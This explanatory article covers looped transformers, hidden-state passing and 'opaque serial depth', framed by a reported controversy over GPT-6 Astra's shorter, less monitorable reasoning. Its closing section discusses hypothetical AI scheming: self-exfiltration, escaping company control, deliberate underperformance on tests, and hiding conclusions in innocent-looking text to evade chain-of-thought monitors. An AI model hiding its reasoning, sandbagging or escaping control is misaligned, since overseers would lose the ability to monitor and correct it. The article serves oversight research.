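Looping can make the third explanation, unstable training, more important. A block that enlarges some part of a vector does so again on every pass, whereas different layers are less likely to all enlarge the same part. Training also adds up the updates from every pass and applies them to one set of weights, so a single adjustment changes all the passes.

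Geiping and colleagues had two failed runs before they succeeded with Huginn:

- In the first, each pass mixed information between tokens until the vectors for all tokens were nearly identical, and the loss stopped improving.
- In the second, the model learned to ignore the result of the previous pass. Its loss was the same with 1 pass as with 32, so the repeated passes were useless.

They solved both problems by normalising before and after each part of a layer, merging e and s with a learned matrix, and cutting the learning rate to a tenth. The choice of normalisation had made almost no difference in their small test models, so a developer planning a looped flagship model can't rely on small trials alone.

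### The reports about GPT-6 Astra

Looping became a public controversy on 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI was expected to release GPT-6 Astra. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved the model but would make less of its thinking visible. The technique was recurrent depth. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, responded that if the report was true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date" (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*).

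OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied the next day that the reporting was confused. He said the computation graph of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, had a depth "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He didn't deny that Astra used looping, and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited the looping to keep the model's written reasoning legible.

Pachocki's statement limits the total depth but reveals little about the design. If GPT-4 had 120 layers, as the leaked description claims, and his measure follows the number of executed layers, Astra executes at most 240. A model with 60 stored layers could reach that number by running them all four times, or by running 50 of them once and the other ten 19 times. The guess in the LessWrong analysis is three or four passes, but nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed this. The statement covers only the models OpenAI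 had in September 2026.

Raschka considers looping a small change that doesn't by itself suppress written reasoning. A repeated layer adds hidden computation before the next token, as any other layer does. He accepts that a model with more passes may need to write fewer intermediate steps, but he expects the same of a larger ordinary model. In his view, either the journalists misunderstood looping or Astra uses another technique that hides its reasoning.

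Researchers at Redwood give depth more weight. Sheffield and colleagues treat it as a proxy for how much step-by-step thinking a model can do without writing it out. On this view, greater depth, whether from loops or new layers, could have contributed to Astra's shorter reasoning. After the release, Greenblatt wrote that Astra seemed able to solve hard competition mathematics "entirely in its head", according to Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026).

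Raschka also thinks that extra passes can replace some writing, so the disagreement is only about how much they did so in Astra. OpenAI could measure this by training the same model with different numbers of passes and comparing how much each version writes. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reported that some architectural changes improve reasoning without written steps, and so does a lower loss before fine-tuning. A better model of any design can therefore be expected to write less. Pachocki had already warned in September that monitoring written reasoning was becoming less reliable "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes" (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Astra*).

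Many critics worried less about Astra than about the precedent. Several safety experts Kahn interviewed feared that OpenAI would make the technique normal and that competitors would take it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made this point to Pachocki and urged him to lead work on an industry standard with precise technical limits. Before Pachocki replied, Steven Adler, another former OpenAI researcher, wrote that OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines.

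The LessWrong analysis gives a more specific reason to worry about precedent. An ordinary model's depth is fixed after training, but a developer can run a looped model with more passes at any time. Huginn works with 64 passes, or 260 executed layers, although its training rarely included so many. If competition became fiercer, a company could have its model do more hidden reasoning without training a new one.

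It is uncertain how much a company would gain from this. Nanbeige's developers found little benefit beyond two passes, and Huginn's scores on everyday-language questions barely rose between 16 and 32 passes. In a reply to the analysis, a reader who had experimented with the larger Ouro model reported that its predicted token was the same after every pass more than 95% of the time. This suggests that a large increase in passes would waste most of the extra computation, although the few tokens that change could be the important ones.

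A looped model is probably no harder to monitor than an ordinary model that executes the same number of layers. Looping may even make monitoring easier, because models like Ouro learn to make a usable prediction after every pass, and a monitoring program could record these predictions. But the record would show one word at a time, not why the prediction changed.

### Passing hidden state from one token to the next

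A looped model with a fixed number of passes still has limited depth. After the last pass, the top layer's result returns to the bottom layer only through the token the model outputs. Some newer designs remove this limit by also passing the top layer's hidden vector forward when processing the next token.

Coconut, a design from 2024, lets a model run its layers several times in a row without choosing a word. Zhu and colleagues explain that it feeds the last layer's vector back in as a "continuous thought" where the next word would normally go.

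Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, keep the written words and add a hidden channel beside them. Let h be the top layer's vector for the previous token and e the embedding of the word the model has just chosen. The input for the next step is

input = (A·h) × gate(B·e),

where A and B are learned matrices. The gate turns each number in B·e into a value between 0 and 1, and the multiplication goes number by number. The chosen word therefore controls how much of each part of the hidden vector reaches the bottom layer. This adds less than 1% to the computation for a token, and the token still goes through each layer only once.

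The change hardly affects speed, but it greatly lengthens the chain of computation that can run without passing through readable text. The table compares three versions of a 96-layer model, each writing 1,000 tokens.

| Design | Executed layers per token | Longest chain of layers that avoids text |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stack | 96 | 96 |
| Same stack, run twice | 192 | 192 |
| Same stack, passing hidden state on | 96 | 96,000 |

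In Wang, Cai and colleagues' design, the top layer's result no longer has to fit into a single word. The text may still look like normal reasoning while important intermediate results travel through the hidden channel. The number of layers then no longer limits how long the model can reason without writing its steps down, so Sheffield and colleagues' formal measure of depth rises. Wang, Cai and colleagues stress that their design does not make generation as a whole deeper, since an ordinary model runs just as many layers in sequence to write the same text.

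The main obstacle is training. Each token now depends on the finished result of the one before, so the model can no longer process a whole text at once. Wang, Cai and colleagues get around this with an approximation. They process the whole text once as usual, shift the top layer's vectors along by one position, and process the text again with these as extra input. After k rounds, information from one token can influence the inputs of the next k − 1 tokens.

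One run used a single round for 75% of the training batches, two rounds for 22% and three for 3%. That averages 1.28 rounds per batch, so the method needs about 28% more forward passes than ordinary training. With the three-round batches, the model remained stable for 1,000 rounds, but without them it became unstable when it passed its state along for more steps than it had during training.

The resulting models, with a billion parameters and up to 400 billion training tokens, matched or came close to ordinary models trained on about 1.5 times as much text. They also often wrote shorter reasoning, as we would expect if some of the reasoning had moved into the hidden channel. But better performance could itself shorten the written reasoning, and these models are small, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the reasoning is hidden.

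*Attention Latent Feedback* (November 2026) extends the idea by passing on the outputs of individual attention and feed-forward parts as well as the final vector. A looped model may not need a new design. Geiping and colleagues found that Huginn could start each token from the previous token's final s instead of random numbers, without extra training. It then needed one or two fewer passes per token on average, and its hidden chain of computation could grow with every token it wrote.

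## How much unwritten reasoning a fixed depth allows, and how fast it may grow

Layer count is a poor way to compare an ordinary transformer with a looped one, or with a model that passes hidden vectors from token to token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues defined a measure called opaque serial depth, which counts elementary steps instead. By this measure, ordinary transformers have deepened slowly, and a forecast based on current trends has their depth doubling every three to four years. The amount of reasoning models can do without writing anything down has grown much faster.

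### From layers to elementary steps

Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat a model as a circuit of small operations called gates. A gate combines two numbers, for example by adding them, or applies a simple function to one number. The circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from input to output. Many circuits can compute the same function, so they use the depth of the shallowest one of reasonable size. Without the size limit, a circuit could compute anything in very few steps by storing a giant table of answers.

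Take a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

1. Each unit in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies a nonlinear function, which takes 2 steps.
2. Each unit in the second multiplies its four inputs by weights (1 step, since the multiplications run side by side), adds the results in pairs (2 steps) and applies the nonlinear function (1 step).
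3. The output multiplies four numbers by weights and adds them up, which takes 3 steps.

When a language model writes an answer, its computation can be drawn as a circuit that contains one copy of the model for every token, with the tokens connecting the copies. The user of the measure marks some points in this circuit as readable. Opaque serial depth is the longest path between two readable points with no other readable point in between. If every token counts as readable, a thousand-token answer has the same opaque depth as a single forward pass over the full text.

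Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to decide whether a given point in a model is readable. One is to check whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning by looking at that point alone. The other is to consider what training rewarded there. Training to imitate human writing makes a token likely to mean what it appears to mean, while heavy training for correct answers alone makes this less likely.

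Sheffield and colleagues replace this judgement with a fixed rule. A token counts as readable if the model learned to produce it by imitating text or other material that people understand, and if training doesn't send gradients back through it. Developers also must not have since added symbols without a human meaning or trained the model to use its tokens as a code for some other kind of data. Ordinary reinforcement learning is allowed, even if it garbles the chain of thought.

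The rule lets a developer calculate a model's depth before training it, but it gives the same depth for a model whose reasoning nobody can follow as for one that reasons in clear English. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' question-answering test would distinguish the two, but it can only be run once the model exists.

Sheffield and colleagues also allow more powerful gates, which can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers. A unit with four inputs then needs 2 steps instead of 4, because the first gates can multiply and add at once, and the last can add and apply the nonlinear function. For Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, Brown-Cohen and colleagues get 4,490 steps, while Sheffield and colleagues get 1,954. Both numbers are upper bounds, since nobody can prove that a shallower circuit doesn't exist. Depths should therefore be compared only when they were calculated by the same method, and Sheffield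 and colleagues advise companies with secret designs to report depth as a multiple of a public model's.

### Why layers dominate the count

Sheffield and colleagues' approximation for a standard transformer is

serial depth ≈ L · (4·⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17),

where S is the context length in tokens and the brackets mean rounding up. The logarithms come from adding numbers in pairs. Four matrix multiplications per layer contribute about log₂ d steps each: one produces the queries, keys and values, one converts the attention output, and two belong to the feed-forward part. The weighted average over earlier tokens contributes log₂ S. Of the remaining 17 steps, 7 come from comparing a query with a key of 128 numbers, 2 from the feed-forward part's fourfold inner width, and 8 from everything else.

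| | GPT-2 XL | GPT-3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers L | 48 | 96 | 126 |
| Width d | 1,600 | 12,288 | 16,384 |
| ⌈log₂ d⌉ | 11 | 14 | 14 |
| Context length S | 1,024 | 2,048 | 131,072 |
| ⌈log₂ S⌉ | 10 | 11 | 17 |
| Steps per layer | 71 | 84 | 90 |
| Serial depth | 3,408 | 8,064 | 11,340 |

For Gemma 3 1B, the formula gives 1,976, close to the 1,954 that Sheffield and colleagues worked out by hand.

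Widening a model adds few steps. Doubling GPT-3's width would quadruple its parameters but add only four steps to each layer, raising the total by 5%, from 8,064 to 8,448. Using the same number of parameters for four times as many layers would raise the total to 32,256. Extending GPT-3's context from 2,048 tokens to a million would add 11% to the original total.

It is less clear how mixtures of experts compare with dense models. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that mixtures probably have lower depth. But in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) used an open-source calculator from Google DeepMind and got an upper bound of 21,235 steps for a Gemma 4 mixture of experts with 26 billion parameters, and 13,750 for a dense Gemma 4 with 31 billion. The higher bound may just mean that the calculator found a less efficient circuit.

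### Designs that strain the definition

Trivial calculations can inflate the count, as do the loops that rescale tables of 16 numbers in DeepSeek-V4-Pro. If Sheffield and colleagues leave these loops out, the longest remaining path is only 25% shorter, presumably because other calculations of similar length run in parallel. To fix the inflated count, they consider allowing a bigger gate. A table of sixteen 32-bit numbers has 512 bits, so a gate with two 256-bit inputs could take in the whole table and finish the loop in one step. But such a gate could also compute small learned parts of a network in one step, so the definition would have to treat the weights as inputs instead of building them into the gates.

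Kimi K3's linear attention updates a running state at every token, but a text of a million tokens doesn't require a million steps in a row, because the updates are linear and two successive ones can be merged into one. A circuit can merge them in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so on, which takes 20 rounds for a million tokens. Each round multiplies matrices, so the layer is still somewhat deeper than ordinary attention. Older recurrent networks have nonlinear updates, which don't merge this way. For those networks, Brown-Cohen and colleagues' bound grows with the number of layers plus the number of tokens. With 93 layers and 100,000 tokens, that sum is more than a thousand times the number of layers alone.

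DiffusionGemma's calculated depth of unwritten reasoning depends heavily on what counts as readable. This Google DeepMind model starts from a block of random tokens and revises the whole block up to 48 times. Between revisions it passes on the current tokens and, for each position, a vector that blends word embeddings according to how likely the model considers each word. If these vectors count as hidden, Engels and colleagues calculate a depth of 608,016 steps, which is 28.6 times that of the Gemma 4 model from which DiffusionGemma derives. If the vectors count as readable, the depth falls to 23,571 steps, or 1.1 times that of Gemma 4. The higher number is a worst case, because DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16 revisions.

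Engels and colleagues tested whether the vectors are readable by cutting each blend down to its most likely words. The model's benchmark scores held up when they kept only eight words per position, or only words with a probability of at least 3%. Most of the words above the probability cutoff matched or resembled words at or near the same position in the final text. The eight-word lists were less informative because, late in the process, the model often gives one word nearly all the probability and the other seven are arbitrary.

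These results favour the lower number for the model as released. Sheffield and colleagues' rule still gives the higher one, because the model's training to imitate text included no such blends. The rule is a reasonable way to judge what the design could become. Engels and colleagues themselves warn that extensive reinforcement learning could make the vectors much harder to read.

Looped models can build long hidden chains of computation through their stored keys and values. Normally each pass through the repeated layers stores its own keys and values, and a token's first pass reads only what earlier tokens stored on their first pass. Geiping and colleagues, who built Huginn, proposed reusing this storage to save memory. If a model makes eight passes per token but has room for only four sets of keys and values, the fifth pass overwrites the first, and the next token's first pass reads what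 the previous token stored on its fifth. Each token then lengthens the chain by four passes, so 1,000 tokens can produce a chain of about 4,000 passes that never goes through the text.

Sheffield and colleagues agree that the depth of this variant grows in proportion to the number of tokens. Limiting passes per token therefore isn't enough to limit hidden reasoning. Outsiders would also have to know how a model's cache works, and Pachocki's statement about Astra's depth didn't cover that.

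Depth also doesn't measure some changes. If several deeply recurrent agents began to exchange hidden vectors instead of text, the longest chain might barely grow, although far more computation would be hidden. Sheffield and colleagues suggest also tracking the total arithmetic of such a connected group.

### A forecast and its record

For ordinary transformers, Sheffield and colleagues forecast growth in depth from three premises:

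1. Depth grows as the fourth root of N, the number of active parameters. This rounds the exponent of 0.26 that they fitted to open models.
2. N grows as the square root of C, the training compute, because the Chinchilla laws recommend dividing extra compute equally between parameters and text.
3. C grows fivefold a year.

Depth then grows as C^(1/8), or by a factor of 5^(1/8) ≈ 1.22 a year, and doubles in about 3.4 years. If dense models keep their proportions, as is optimal under Liu and Gore's formula, the exponent in the first premise is 1/3 instead, and depth grows by a factor of 1.31 a year and doubles in 2.6 years.

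We can test the forecast on the six years from GPT-3 to 2026, over which fivefold annual growth multiplies compute by about 15,600. Starting from GPT-3's 96 layers, the fourth-root version predicts about 320 layers for 2026 and the cube-root version predicts 480. Kimi K3 has 93, and no flagship with a published count has had more than 126. The forecast is for serial depth rather than layers, but the two are close enough to proportional that this can't explain the gap.

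The table applies the premises separately to three models, always starting from GPT-3.

| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 120× | 31× | – |
| Layers predicted from compute, C^(1/8) | 175 | 147 | – |
| Active parameters | 2.3× | 0.28× | 0.59× |
| Layers predicted from active parameters, N^(1/4) | 118 | 70 | 84 |
| Layers predicted from active parameters, N^(1/3) | 127 | 63 | 81 |
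| Actual layers | 126 | 61 | 93 |

Both versions of the first premise come fairly close when given the right number of active parameters. The agreement is partly luck, since the fourth-root rule predicts 63 layers for GLM-4.5, which has 92. Still, the first premise is not the main source of error.

The second premise was badly wrong. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on fewer than two tokens per parameter, while Meta used about 38 for Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek used about 670 per active parameter for V4-Pro. Developers used most of the extra compute to train on more text rather than to add active parameters. The third premise also fails for these models, although closed models may have followed the frontier trend more closely.

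Future growth in depth therefore depends mostly on active parameters. Part of the shift towards text made up for how little text GPT-3 had for its size, and developers can't repeat that correction. Moonshot has already gone the other way with Kimi K3. If parameters and text share extra compute equally from now on, the 2030 successor to a 93-layer model from 2026 would have about 210 layers by the fourth-root rule, or about 270 by the cube-root rule. If text and experts continue to take most of the compute, depth could stay where it is.

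A design change could immediately push depth past either forecast. Running every layer twice adds as much depth as 3.4 years of growth at the fourth-root rate, and passing hidden vectors along a chain of 1,000 tokens adds the equivalent of 34 years.

### What models can do without writing

A limit on the number of steps doesn't fix how much a model gets done in each one. Researchers measure ability directly with a time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, defines the 50% horizon as the task length, measured by how long human experts need, at which a model is expected to succeed half the time. The relevant horizon here is the one measured when the model must answer without any written reasoning.

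*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* uses a suite of such tests called Think Fast, which covers mathematics, science questions, puzzles, programming and detecting sabotage. In 31 of the tests the model answers with a single token, and in six it writes a longer answer without writing out any reasoning. Each problem has an estimate of how long a person would need to solve it, and a curve fitted to the results gives the solving time at which the model's success rate falls to half.

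On this suite, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has a horizon of 3.0 minutes, with a margin of error from under one minute to about an hour. Before Astra, the horizon had been doubling roughly once a year, according to Subramani, who tested Astra independently. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that the developers of Think Fast, using data from 2019 to April 2026, predicted that the horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Published flagship models became little or no deeper after 2020, so most of the horizon's growth before Astra must have come from models doing more with the layers they had, unless closed models grew much deeper than open ones.

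Astra reached the end-of-decade level in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute measured Astra's horizon on competition mathematics at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute had limited time for testing and warns that Astra's figure may be too high if the model saw some of the problems in training.

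The Think Fast result is similar but rests on a debatable assumption. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the tests, so the suite has too few hard problems to show where its success rate falls to half. A plain fit to the single-token tests gives 2.5 hours, with no upper limit on the margin of error. To constrain the fit, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* adds ten imaginary tests with problems that take people 2 to 96 hours, and assumes that Astra would fail all of them. This lowers the estimate to 19 minutes. Removing the tests that Astra has mastered, instead of adding imaginary ones, gives 9 minutes. The post's final estimate is 8 minutes to an hour, most likely 15 to 40 minutes.

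One commenter objected that the data don't support a score of zero on two-hour problems, and that Astra might well solve half of them. On this view, the results show only that the horizon is above about 8 minutes. The objection seems right about the upper limit. A single horizon also doesn't show how much Astra's performance varies between tests. Among the tests with a usable result of their own, horizons range from 15 seconds on KenKen number puzzles to well over an hour on spotting sabotage from an agent's actions.

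The table shows accuracy without written reasoning on some of the tests.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Chained lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Abstract visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 1% | 55% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 64% | 89% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |

Filler text can improve a model's accuracy without adding depth. Astra's accuracy on competition mathematics rose by 12 percentage points when the prompt ended with the numbers from 1 to 500 as filler. Filler made little difference on most of the other tests, and it lowered the score on one. In an ordinary transformer, extra prompt tokens allow more parallel computation but add no serial steps. The same would be true of a looped model, unless it reuses its cache across passes in the way described above.

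### Counting the links in a chain

Time horizons measured in minutes are weak evidence of how many serial steps a model can perform, because a person may spend half an hour on a mathematics problem trying ideas that a model can try in parallel. Subramani tested serial reasoning more directly with 24 newly written prompts, most of which chain several facts together, and ran each at least 20 times per model. OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens in any run.

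Four of the questions ask for the same chemical element. To answer the shortest one, a model has to recall which inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in his surname and find the element with that atomic number. The other three describe Belgrade less and less directly. In the counts below, each fact or operation is one link.

| How the question identifies Belgrade | Links | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
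|---|---|---|---|
| By name | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| As the capital farthest down the Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% |
| Same, with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% |
| Same, with Ulm as Albert Einstein's birthplace | 6 | 20% | 0% |

Subramani puts Astra's limit at about four or five links when some of the facts are fairly obscure, and Sol's at two or three. Subramani first suspected that memorisation explained the 30-minute result, but these questions were new, so Astra can't simply have memorised them. It may still have skipped some links, for example by associating Ulm directly with Belgrade.

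A person who knows the facts could answer any of these questions in under two minutes, so Astra's half-hour horizon in mathematics doesn't carry over to every kind of thinking. The results also fit the earlier evidence that models use far fewer dependent steps than they have layers, since Astra begins to fail after a handful of links even if it executes only 100 layers.

It is unclear how much of Astra's improvement comes from its architecture. Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could be two or three times as deep as OpenAI's earlier models, which may have been shallower than GPT-4. But Astra's mathematics horizon is almost nine times Sol's, so depth alone explains the improvement only if the horizon grows faster than depth. OpenAI attributes the change to a more capable model. Subramani finds that explanation unconvincing without a mechanism, and suggests that looping helps because the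 model can look up facts stored in its early layers again on each pass.

That fits the finding that small looped models do better on simple reasoning than ordinary models of equal depth. If the effect holds in large models, it weakens the argument in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* that a 32-layer model run twice is no harder to monitor than a 64-layer model run once, because the looped model could do more unwritten reasoning at the same depth. However, nobody outside OpenAI knows for certain that Astra is looped, and a better-trained ordinary model might have improved just as much.

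These results are a reason to track ability as well as depth, which Sheffield and colleagues favour because each measure has a weakness the other lacks. A developer can calculate depth before training, but depth sets only an upper limit on serial steps. Tests of ability come closer to the real concern, but their results depend on how much effort the tester puts into drawing that ability out. A model may perform below its ability when told to answer at once, and fine-tuning it on similar problems may teach it skills it didn't have.

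### Whether a model could plan unseen

According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Sheffield and colleagues worry mainly about harmful projects that take a lot of thought, such as an AI system starting an unauthorised copy of itself on its developer's computers. A model can consider many options in parallel, but it eventually has to choose a strategy, find its flaws and revise it, which may take more steps than one forward pass allows. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a result from complexity theory that supports this. Under widely believed conjectures, no low-depth circuit can solve the general problem of choosing a series of actions whose outcomes are partly random. Like the proofs about chain of thought, this result concerns problems that grow without limit, so it doesn't rule out a model working out a short plan within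 100 layers.

Some harmful behaviour needs very little planning. Subramani guesses that the simple form of deliberately doing badly on a test takes at most about three links of reasoning, while escaping from a company's control takes many. By that estimate, even Sol could do the simple form without writing anything down. Subramani acknowledges that the guess for escape is vaguer.

Two tests in Think Fast, both labelled strategic scheming, come closest to measuring planning. Astra scored 85% on the open-ended version and 92% on the numerical version, compared with 36% and 68% for GPT-5.5. Each test has only about 100 questions, and answers in the open-ended version can run over many tokens, so the model isn't limited to a single pass there. Both tests measure what a model can do when asked, and they provide no evidence that Astra makes secret plans unprompted.

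One commenter on *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* argued that even four minutes of hidden thought is enough for a person to wonder about escape and think of a harmless-looking way to explore it, and that a model could do this repeatedly during a long task. Another replied that 15 to 60 minutes is too little for long-term planning against competent monitors, but found the trend very worrying.

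Repeated rounds of unwritten reasoning help an ordinary transformer less than they would help a person. A person who thinks for four minutes, ten times, can start each time from the previous conclusion. In an ordinary transformer, a conclusion formed near the top layer can return to the bottom layers only through a written token. Ten hidden rounds therefore remain ten short pieces of reasoning, unless the model encodes its conclusions in innocent-looking text. Designs that pass hidden vectors forward or reuse their cache across passes remove this restriction.
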